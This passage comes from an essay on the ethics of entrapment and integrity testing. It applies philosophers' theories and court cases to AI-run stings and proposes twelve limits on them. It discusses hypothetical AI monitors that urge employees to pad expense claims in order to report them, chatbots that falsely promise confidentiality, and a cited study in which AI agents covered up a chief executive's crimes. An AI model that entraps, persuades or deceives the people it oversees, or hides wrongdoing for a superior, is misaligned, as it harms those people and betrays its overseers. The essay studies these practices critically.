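The ranking compares acts that are otherwise alike, so a cruel temptation can still be worse than a mild request. A monitor that placed a large refund in the account of an employee facing eviction would probably do more wrong than one that suggested adding two kilometres to a mileage claim. The argument also concerns the entrapper's conduct and does not settle whether the target has been wronged, the question Howard and Haeg try to answer.

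Hill and colleagues generally accept virtue tests when the tester wants the target to pass and failure would not do disproportionate harm. Otherwise, it counts heavily against any of the three practices if the tester believes the target would not go on to do something as bad, or if the tester does not intend the test to prevent such acts. Very high stakes can outweigh both objections. They imagine a police chief who thinks all his officers are honest and leaves money around headquarters to prove it, because the town will riot if he can't.

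### Whether the target would have done it anyway

The arguments of Lippke, Haeg, and Hill and colleagues all depend heavily on what the target would otherwise have done. Luke Hunt, a philosopher and former FBI agent, doubts that anyone can know this. In *The Possible World Defense*, on the Blog of the APA, he imagines a café owner who sells sugary coffee to a customer trying to stick to green tea. The owner says the customer would have bought it elsewhere anyway. Whether that is true might depend on something as small as what the customer had for breakfast. Hunt adds that assuming someone will offend treats them as incapable of responsible choice and distracts courts from what the police did.

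His doubts are strongest when a court uses the prediction to convict. Deciding whom to test requires less certainty, and a judge could approve a test on good evidence of a plan, such as messages arranging a robbery.

The prediction must also account for what the target believed about getting caught. In *United States v. Woo Wai* (1915), described by Yaffe, immigration agents pretended to be corrupt and proposed a smuggling scheme. Woo Wai was reluctant because he expected to be caught, until the agents assured him they would help conceal the scheme. An appeals court found too little evidence that he had been predisposed to the crime. An employee who padded a claim only after the monitor promised that finance would never see the chat could also argue that they had not been predisposed to do it.

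### Whose intention is it when software chooses the words?

Hill and colleagues' definition requires an entrapper who intends to expose the target, and Haeg's explanation depends on that intention. Suppose a manager tells the expense monitor to "find out who would cheat". The manager intends a virtue test, but the monitor's language model writes, "Everyone rounds up. I'll approve it." There are three ways to identify the intention.

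One option is to attribute the intention to the operator. This works if the manager asked the monitor to persuade people, and it can work if the manager only planned for the possibility that it would. Haeg suggests treating a conditional intention like an ordinary one when it leads someone to plan and prepare in the same way. A manager who expects the monitor to talk some people into padding, and has drafted their dismissal letters, is planning much as an entrapper would. But a manager who never imagined that the monitor would suggest anything had no such plan.

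The intention could instead belong to the system. Haeg follows philosophers who describe intentions by their function: someone who intends a result takes the steps needed to reach it and rules out actions that would prevent it. A company could check whether its monitor's behaviour fits this description. Suppose the monitor urges padding in 300 of 1,000 simulated conversations. The company then removes the monitor's ability to report anyone and repeats the test. If the urging almost stops, the monitor was urging padding in order to report people. If the urging continues unchanged, the model may only be imitating a friendly colleague, in which case it would not be entrapping anyone by Hill and colleagues' definition.

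A sceptic could answer that a thermostat also corrects its course, though nobody thinks it intends to warm the room. Haeg calls intentions mental states, and whether a language model has any is disputed. Even if it does, that would not settle who should answer to the employee, because blaming the software would not compensate them.

The remaining possibility is that nobody intended the entrapment and the wrong is recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. According to Haeg, the philosopher Hochan Kim accepts that entrapment can be reckless or even negligent. Haeg disagrees. In his counterexample, an officer persuades Harry to start a fight with Charlie so that the officer can arrest Charlie, but a colleague unexpectedly arrests both. Haeg thinks the officer did not entrap Harry, because he had set no trap for him.

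That may be right about the word "entrapment", but Harry still has a serious complaint. An employee also has one if a company rewards its AI monitor for every violation it reports, sees in the logs that the monitor has begun suggesting violations to employees, and leaves it running. Recklessness is the best basis for blaming the company, because it doesn't require anyone to settle what the model intended. If a manager reads the log and still dismisses the employee, the decision to punish is plainly the manager's own.

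### Whether scale adds a new wrong

Much of what is wrong with a large sting is also wrong with a small one, but the large one affects more people. If the monitor urges 10,000 employees to pad their claims and 9,500 refuse, Hill and colleagues' argument against such requests applies to all 10,000. Howard's argument also applies to the people who refused, if the request made them even slightly more likely to cheat.

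At scale, a company can test everyone in the same way, so nobody can say that it singled them out, which is what Dillof feared. But equal treatment doesn't justify a test that is wrong in itself.

Repeated offers are more troubling. Lippke cites Richard McAdams's worry that agents might repeat an offer until the target accepts in a vulnerable moment, and proposes that agents get new permission from a court before each approach. That safeguard matters more for software, which can repeat an offer very easily.

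Constant testing also seems to add a wrong that a single test does not. Hill and colleagues observe that trusting someone always gives them an opportunity to do wrong, and that this is harmless in itself. For example, an employer who lets staff approve their own taxi fares is trusting them. But if any fare might be a test, staff can no longer tell whether their employer trusts them, and a new colleague can't tell whether a friendly suggestion about expenses is a test. One staged claim would hardly have this effect, but thousands could, even if every employee passed.

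### What each theory would allow

The table applies four of the theories to the earlier cases. None of the philosophers discussed most of these cases, so the verdicts are inferences from their arguments.

| Case | Dworkin | Howard | Hill and colleagues | Lippke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to Jacobson | Wrong, because the government had no good reason to suspect him | Wrong, because the letters worked on his moral beliefs | Very hard to justify | Forbidden, because he had shown no active intention |
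| Project Raphael | Doubtful, because police suspected part of a website and not the man | Wrong to men who wanted only adults | Hard to justify, but the danger to children might outweigh this | Doubtful for men who had shown no interest in minors |
| Bag of cash given to a passing New York officer | Wrong if nothing pointed to that officer | Wrong if it made theft more likely | Usually allowed if the testers want the officer to pass | Forbidden, if his rules for citizens also cover police |
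| Repeated offers to Cavca | Wrong, because nothing pointed to him | Wrong | Hard to justify, though consent to testing would help | Forbidden, especially after he refused |
| ANOM phones | Allowed, because users planned their own crimes | Wrong if the false promise made crimes more likely | Easier to justify, because the FBI asked for no crime | His limits on offers barely apply |
| Honorlock's decoy sites | Mostly outside the argument, which concerns the state | Little objection, because the student is already cheating | Easier to justify than entrapment | Too minor a wrong to justify a sting |
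| Overwatch persona that proposes a crime | Allowed only against suspects | Wrong | Hard to justify | Allowed only for serious crimes, with proof of intention and no pressure |
| Scanning chats for threats | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Haeg would object to most of the stings that Lippke forbids, but for a different reason: he thinks the target has grounds to complain about being manipulated. He could accept deceiving ANOM's traffickers, who were already committing crimes. Squires's point about surroundings is most relevant to Project Raphael, whose advertisements looked ordinary to men who already used that part of Backpage but would have seemed very unusual almost anywhere else.

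The theories differ most on the test of the New York officer with the bag. Hill and colleagues can accept it because handing over lost property is an ordinary part of police work and the tester may sincerely hope that the officer turns the bag in. Howard cannot accept it as easily, because the tester's hopes do not change how tempting the cash is. A police force could narrow the disagreement by putting less money in the bag.

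## What the cases share, and limits for AI overseers

Whether a sting is fair depends largely on who offered what to whom, and on why they chose that person. The eight cases compare as follows:

| Case | Who ran it | Grounds for suspicion | Offer | Statement about privacy | Consequence for the target | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to Jacobson | US postal and customs agents | A legal purchase from a bookstore | Illegal magazines, after 26 months of letters | False promise that nobody could open the mail without a judge's authorisation | Conviction, later overturned | Courts, after the arrest |
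| Project Raphael | York Regional Police | Evidence of minors in one part of a website | Paid sex with a supposed minor | None known | 104 arrests | Courts, after the arrests |
| New York integrity tests | Police internal affairs bureau | Complaints about an officer or place, or only a general risk | Cash, valuables or a chance to break rules | None, but some scenes left officers apparently alone | Discipline, dismissal or prosecution | Prosecutors beforehand, a commission and courts afterwards |
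| Test of Cavca | Moldova's anti-corruption agency | A proven risk in the inspectorate, but nothing against Cavca | Several bribes, then a chainsaw | The law required notice of tests, which Cavca said he never got | Dismissal and five years out of public service | A judge before and after, then the European Court |
| ANOM | FBI and other police forces | Buying an expensive phone through criminal contacts | A phone, but no particular crime | False promise that messages were secret | Prosecution | Reportedly a misled Lithuanian judge, then German and Australian courts |
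| Honorlock's decoy sites | A company working for universities | Searching for an exam question | A "show answer" button | The sites did not name Honorlock | A report to the professor, with penalties up to expulsion | The professor or university |
| Overwatch | A company working for police | A software scan of social media | Conversation with a fictional person | None known | No known arrests by May 2025 | No known court |
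| Chatbots that report users | OpenAI and Anthropic | What the user typed | Nothing | Published policies that many users had not read | A closed account, a police visit or prosecution | Company staff, then police and courts |

### Patterns and exceptions

The operators rarely suspected a particular person before making contact. The authorities in Canada and Moldova relied on evidence about a place or a group, and the FBI on what kind of customer bought such phones. The exceptions are New York's targeted tests and the two cases in which the target acted first, by searching for an exam question or typing a threat.

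Only the agents in the Jacobson and ANOM cases are known to have lied outright about privacy. The courts did not treat the lie as enough to exclude the evidence in either case. In the other cases, people misjudged whether anyone was watching because the operator kept quiet or staged the scene.

Most outside review came after an arrest or dismissal. A judge's approval of the plan beforehand was not always much protection. The judge in Moldova later decided, without hearing Cavca, that he had failed the test, and the Lithuanian judge reportedly did not know who was running the server.

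Protection against entrapment also depended more on the type of penalty than on its severity. Landon Williams avoided a conviction for selling crack cocaine because of entrapment, while Cavca lost his career over a chainsaw without a proper ruling on whether the tester had entrapped him.

Few operators counted the people who refused. York Regional Police, for example, did not. Employers who send fake phishing emails are the main exception, since their software logs everyone.

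A person wrote or spoke nearly every offer in these cases. Overwatch's software may have made some offers itself, but no court is known to have examined one. Rules for AI-run stings therefore have to rely on analogies with stings run by people and on persuasion experiments that did not involve crime.

### Banning AI-run stings

A ban would let AI systems monitor people passively but leave every sting to humans. A shortage of officers limited how many people Project Raphael could tempt. The best argument for a ban is that software would remove that limit before anyone knows how often a chatbot causes crimes that would not otherwise have happened.

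A ban is also fairly easy to enforce. An inspector can search a log for offers of bribes without deciding what the model intended or how tempting each offer was.

Against this, Police1's *Why blanket AI bans create more risk than they prevent* (2026) argues that banning AI leads to hidden use. An officer could copy a chatbot's suggested replies into a conversation, and the log would show them as the officer's own words. A ban would also prevent some useful stings against people whose victims cannot complain, such as men who pay for sex with children.

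### Applying police rules to AI

Another option is to let software do exactly what a police officer may do. Courts have already worked out most of these rules. In *Ramelson*, the Supreme Court of Canada said the public expects the police not to intrude on privacy, test people's honesty at random, manufacture crimes, break the law to entrap someone, or waste public money on any of this. These expectations apply equally well whether an officer or a program sends the message.

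Existing rules can leave gaps when software writes the messages. The Minneapolis Police Department's *Plainclothes Officers and Undercover Operations* (2026) says that plainclothes officers "shall not intentionally engage in entrapment". An AI persona is not a plainclothes officer, and if it suggests a crime without being instructed to, perhaps nobody intended the entrapment. The department could close this gap by applying the rule to any software it operates, whatever its staff intended.

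A bigger weakness is that courts mostly enforce these rules when a defendant complains. People who refuse an offer seldom find out that the police made it. The rules also do little to protect employees and students, who rarely face a criminal charge.

### Using the rules for integrity tests

Moldova's rules allowed tests without individual suspicion, but required notice and a judge's approval, and allowed only disciplinary penalties. The best argument for this approach, which the European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Cavca*, is that it can expose and deter bribery, which neither side has any reason to report.

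The argument is strongest for people with great power. A corrupt police chief can do much more damage than a corrupt clerk, such as stopping an investigation or ruining an honest subordinate. Powerful people are also harder to report. Some governments already accept this reasoning. According to DCAF, anyone who wants to head Moldova's Police Inspectorate must first pass an integrity test, and many police forces require one for promotion.

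Powerful people usually order the tests, and their subordinates take them. None of the published accounts of the eight cases describes a test of the people who ordered the sting. Testing senior people more often would require a tester they do not control, because a government could otherwise use the tests to remove its opponents. More frequent testing would also catch more people who had been honest until then, so senior people should be audited more closely before they are tested more often.

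The best policy depends on who the target is. Integrity-test rules suit officials who hold real power and know that tests occur. Police rules, with an added ban on persuasion by the model, suit members of the public whom the police suspect of serious crimes. For everyone else, including students, patients and ordinary chatbot users, a ban on AI-run stings is better, because the wrongdoing is usually minor or there are other ways to find it. Employees fall in between, and their employers should have to justify each test.

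### Twelve proposed limits

Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reports that at least two US states, California and Utah, regulate AI-written police reports, and that more than a dozen have laws on related technologies such as facial recognition, drones and number-plate readers. Software that offers people a chance to commit a crime is different from these technologies, and some of the limits below would be new.

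| Limit | Closest precedent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Try passive monitoring first | Canadian courts consider less intrusive methods, and European judges consider milder ones | Precedent |
| Give general notice that tests occur | Moldova's law on integrity tests | Precedent for officials, new for most employees |
| Suspect a person or prove a risk in a group | *R. v. Mack* and *Cavca* | Precedent |
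| Get outside authorisation | Moldova's judge and Hungary's prosecutors | Precedent for the state, new for companies |
| Offer no more than ordinary work presents | England's "unexceptional opportunity" | Precedent |
| Make no new offer after a refusal | Courts count repeated offers against the police | New as a fixed rule |
| Allow no persuasion by the model | Rules against inducement, and the EU's ban on some manipulation | New as a complete ban |
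| Give no false assurance of privacy without individual suspicion of serious wrongdoing | Consumer and data-protection law | New for stings |
| Keep complete logs, including failed approaches | Canadian judges' advice to keep data on an operation's scope | Mostly new |
| Do not punish anyone on the machine's finding alone | EU data-protection law | Precedent |
| Hold a hearing | *Cavca* | Precedent for officials, new for many private employees |
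| Publish the results | New York released some figures | New as a duty |

### Before a test

Passive monitoring should come first because it doesn't tempt anyone, but it can miss hidden crimes. Inspector Truong of York Regional Police said of juvenile sex work that "unless you really look for it, you're not going to find it". Monitoring can also intrude more than a decoy, for example if an employer reads everyone's messages for a year to avoid planting one refund as a test. An operator should therefore be able to skip monitoring if it can show that ordinary records would not reveal the wrongdoing, or that searching them would intrude more than the test.

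People should know that tests occur, though not when or how. Notice alone may deter some misconduct, and DCAF thinks that explaining the purpose and limits of tests also protects morale. Police cannot warn a suspect, but they can tell the public that they use AI personas. *Decoding Transparency* (2026), a report from the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, recommends that police disclose which AI systems they use, why, and under what rules. But notice also puts careful offenders on guard and may make honest employees suspicious of one another.

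The operator should also have evidence against a person, or proof of a specific risk in a defined group, because a failed test means much more where wrongdoing is already common. A human should be able to state that evidence without relying on a risk score. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that uses AI to flag cars as suspicious because of their driving patterns. An AI overseer that picked its own targets this way and then tested them would supply both the suspicion and the proof.

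This limit will protect some offenders who leave no evidence. It is also easy to stretch to allow tests almost anywhere, since almost any large organisation has had a corrupt employee. The evidence should therefore concern the kind of wrongdoing the test invites, and the permission to test should expire after a few months.

Someone outside the operator's chain of command should approve the plan, including the model's instructions and the maximum number of targets. This would make it harder for a manager to use a test against a rival. The reports about ANOM's Lithuanian judge, summarised by Althaus and Samek, show how approval can fail. Approval can also come too late. *What Remains of the ordre public in Transnational Surveillance?* argues that prosecutors' later request for ANOM data rubber-stamped evidence that the police already had. A named person should therefore be answerable for any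 facts left out of the application, and the approver should see the results. If a company pays an outside lawyer to approve its plan, the lawyer has a reason to say yes.

### During a test

The test should offer no greater opportunity for wrongdoing than the target's ordinary work does, so that the result is evidence of how the person normally behaves. The United Nations handbook that the European Court of Human Rights quoted similarly warns against "extreme and unreasonable" temptation. This limit could miss the worst corruption, which involves extraordinary sums. A customs chief who ignores $20 might still accept a year's salary from a smuggler. If smugglers do offer customs chiefs that much, the tester can use evidence of past bribes to set the amount.

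A refusal should end the test, because otherwise the software could keep asking until the person gave in. The best objection to this rule comes from Cavca's case, in which the target may have refused only because a forester was there. The tester could avoid that problem by approaching the person alone from the start, and should need new approval for any later test.

The model should not persuade anyone, since experiments have found that AI can out-argue champion debaters. It could send an approved offer once, in fixed words, and answer factual questions. It should not recommend the act, appeal to friendship or sympathy, or tailor the offer to what it knows about the person. Fixed wording also lets a court compare how different people responded.

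If a persona never tries to persuade, suspects may realise it is fake and stop replying, because real criminals do persuade people. A human officer could then take over, within the usual rules on inducement. The operator should also test the model in simulated conversations before using it, because it may try to persuade people even when instructed not to.

Operators should falsely promise privacy only to people they individually suspect of serious wrongdoing, because such lies expose innocent people's secrets and make honest promises harder to believe. This limit might have blocked ANOM, which would have been a serious loss given how many traffickers it caught. ANOM could meet the limit only if buying the phone was enough by itself to make each buyer a suspect, as the German judges thought. Operators should never make false promises through a medical helpline, a whistleblowing line or any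 other service that depends on confidentiality, even if they suspect a particular user.

### After a test

The operator should keep every message, instruction, discarded draft and refusal, and an outside body should hold a copy. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), AI agents monitoring the staff of a fictional company covered up crimes when its chief executive asked them to. Complete logs also create a file on people who did nothing wrong, so the outside body should separately store the names of those who refused and delete them once any legal challenge is over.

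A person should decide whether to punish anyone. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Model Guidelines for the Use of AI in Law Enforcement* include a guideline on human decision-making. But a busy reviewer may simply agree with the software. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) discusses police AI in terms of "cognitive surrender", which roughly means accepting a machine's answer without thinking it through. Reviewers should read the log before the verdict and write down their own reasons. An employer could check their work by adding a few cases it knows to be wrong. This would also test staff, so the reviewers should know about it.

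A target who fails the test should get a hearing before someone who can overturn the result, and should be able to see the log and question whoever designed the test. This process costs money and reveals the method, which may then be useless for future tests. The operator could ask the target to keep the method confidential, but if the operator won't explain what it did, it should drop the case.

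Operators should publish how many people they tested, how many passed, failed or refused, and what happened to them. The results can expose bad procedures as well as bad employees. In New South Wales, integrity tests helped the police identify 96 management problems, according to DCAF. Annual totals would reveal very little about any persona, though the police in Pinal County withheld details of Overwatch partly because they did not want to "tip our hand to the bad guys", as Criminal Legal News reports. A stronger objection is that honest figures can weaken deterrence when people overestimate how often tests occur, as New York officers did, but the public cannot judge a testing programme without the figures.

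### An expense monitor

Suppose a company wants its monitor to send duplicate refunds to 200 employees in a department where auditors have found false claims. The limits would probably rule this out at the first step. Real duplicate refunds leave a record, so the company can look up who kept them. False claims are also a different kind of wrongdoing from keeping an unexpected payment, so they are weak grounds for this test.

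The test would be easier to defend if the auditors had found that several employees were keeping duplicate refunds and hiding them in ways the records did not show. The company could then warn the department that tests occur and, with outside approval, send each person one refund of an ordinary size. Before treating silence as dishonesty, it should remind everyone to check their accounts, because some people will not have noticed the money. Anyone who still kept it would get a hearing.

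Under these limits, the monitor could never urge an employee to pad a claim. If it did so by mistake, the company should discard the result and tell the employee what happened.

### A "confidential" staff chatbot

Suppose a hospital gives its 5,000 employees a chatbot for questions about work and stress. The chatbot tells them that conversations are confidential but secretly reports any mention of stolen drugs. The hospital has grounds to suspect almost none of them, so it violates the limit on false assurances of privacy.

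Evidence against one pharmacist would not justify the scheme, because the chatbot would still be making the promise to everyone else, some of whom might be using it to ask for help with an addiction. The hospital could instead compare the pharmacist's withdrawals with patients' prescriptions and call the police if they do not match. It could keep the chatbot if it told employees plainly who can read their messages and what it will report.

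### A decoy password in a laboratory

Suppose a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses puts a false password for its freezer controls in a restricted folder. If anyone enters it, an AI overseer locks the account and alerts the security team. This is the easiest of the four systems to defend, because employees with their own passwords have no ordinary reason to use the false one, and the decoy may also catch hackers.

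The laboratory would still have to show that the freezers are at risk, for example with evidence of earlier attempts to break in. The possible harm is so great that weaker evidence might be enough, though this would go further than *Cavca*, which required proof of a risk of corruption. The laboratory should also tell employees that it uses decoys and that they must not try passwords they find.

The overseer must not lead anyone to the bait. If a researcher asked it how to open the freezer and it pointed to the folder, it would be soliciting the breach it was meant to detect. Someone who used the password might have been trying to save samples during a power cut, so the security team should ask for an explanation before anyone considers discipline. The laboratory should also provide a real emergency procedure.

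### A police persona network

Suppose a police force buys 50 AI personas to find adults who approach children online, and also wants to use some of them to talk to student protesters. Using them on the protesters is unjustified because attending a protest is not a crime.

The child-protection personas could pass with tight restrictions. The police would need evidence about a particular person or a narrow part of a website, and a judge would have to approve the plan. The personas should then wait for others to speak first. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* gives a comparable example from drug policing, in which an officer waits where people already sell drugs until a driver pulls up and asks, "How much?" Each persona should give its age in its first message, as Project Raphael's officers could have done. If someone leaves, no other persona should contact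 them.

Privacy would be harder to handle. A man might ask the child persona whether her mother checks her phone, and a truthful answer would end the operation. The persona should not volunteer a false assurance. It could answer "no" only after the man had shown sexual interest in a child, because the police would then suspect him individually of a serious crime. An officer should take over before anyone arranges a meeting.

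DCAF recommends pilot programmes before any large investment in integrity tests, and the same advice applies here. The judge could allow 100 conversations at first and examine all of them, including those the person left. If the personas had persuaded or pursued anyone, the judge should refuse to let the police continue.
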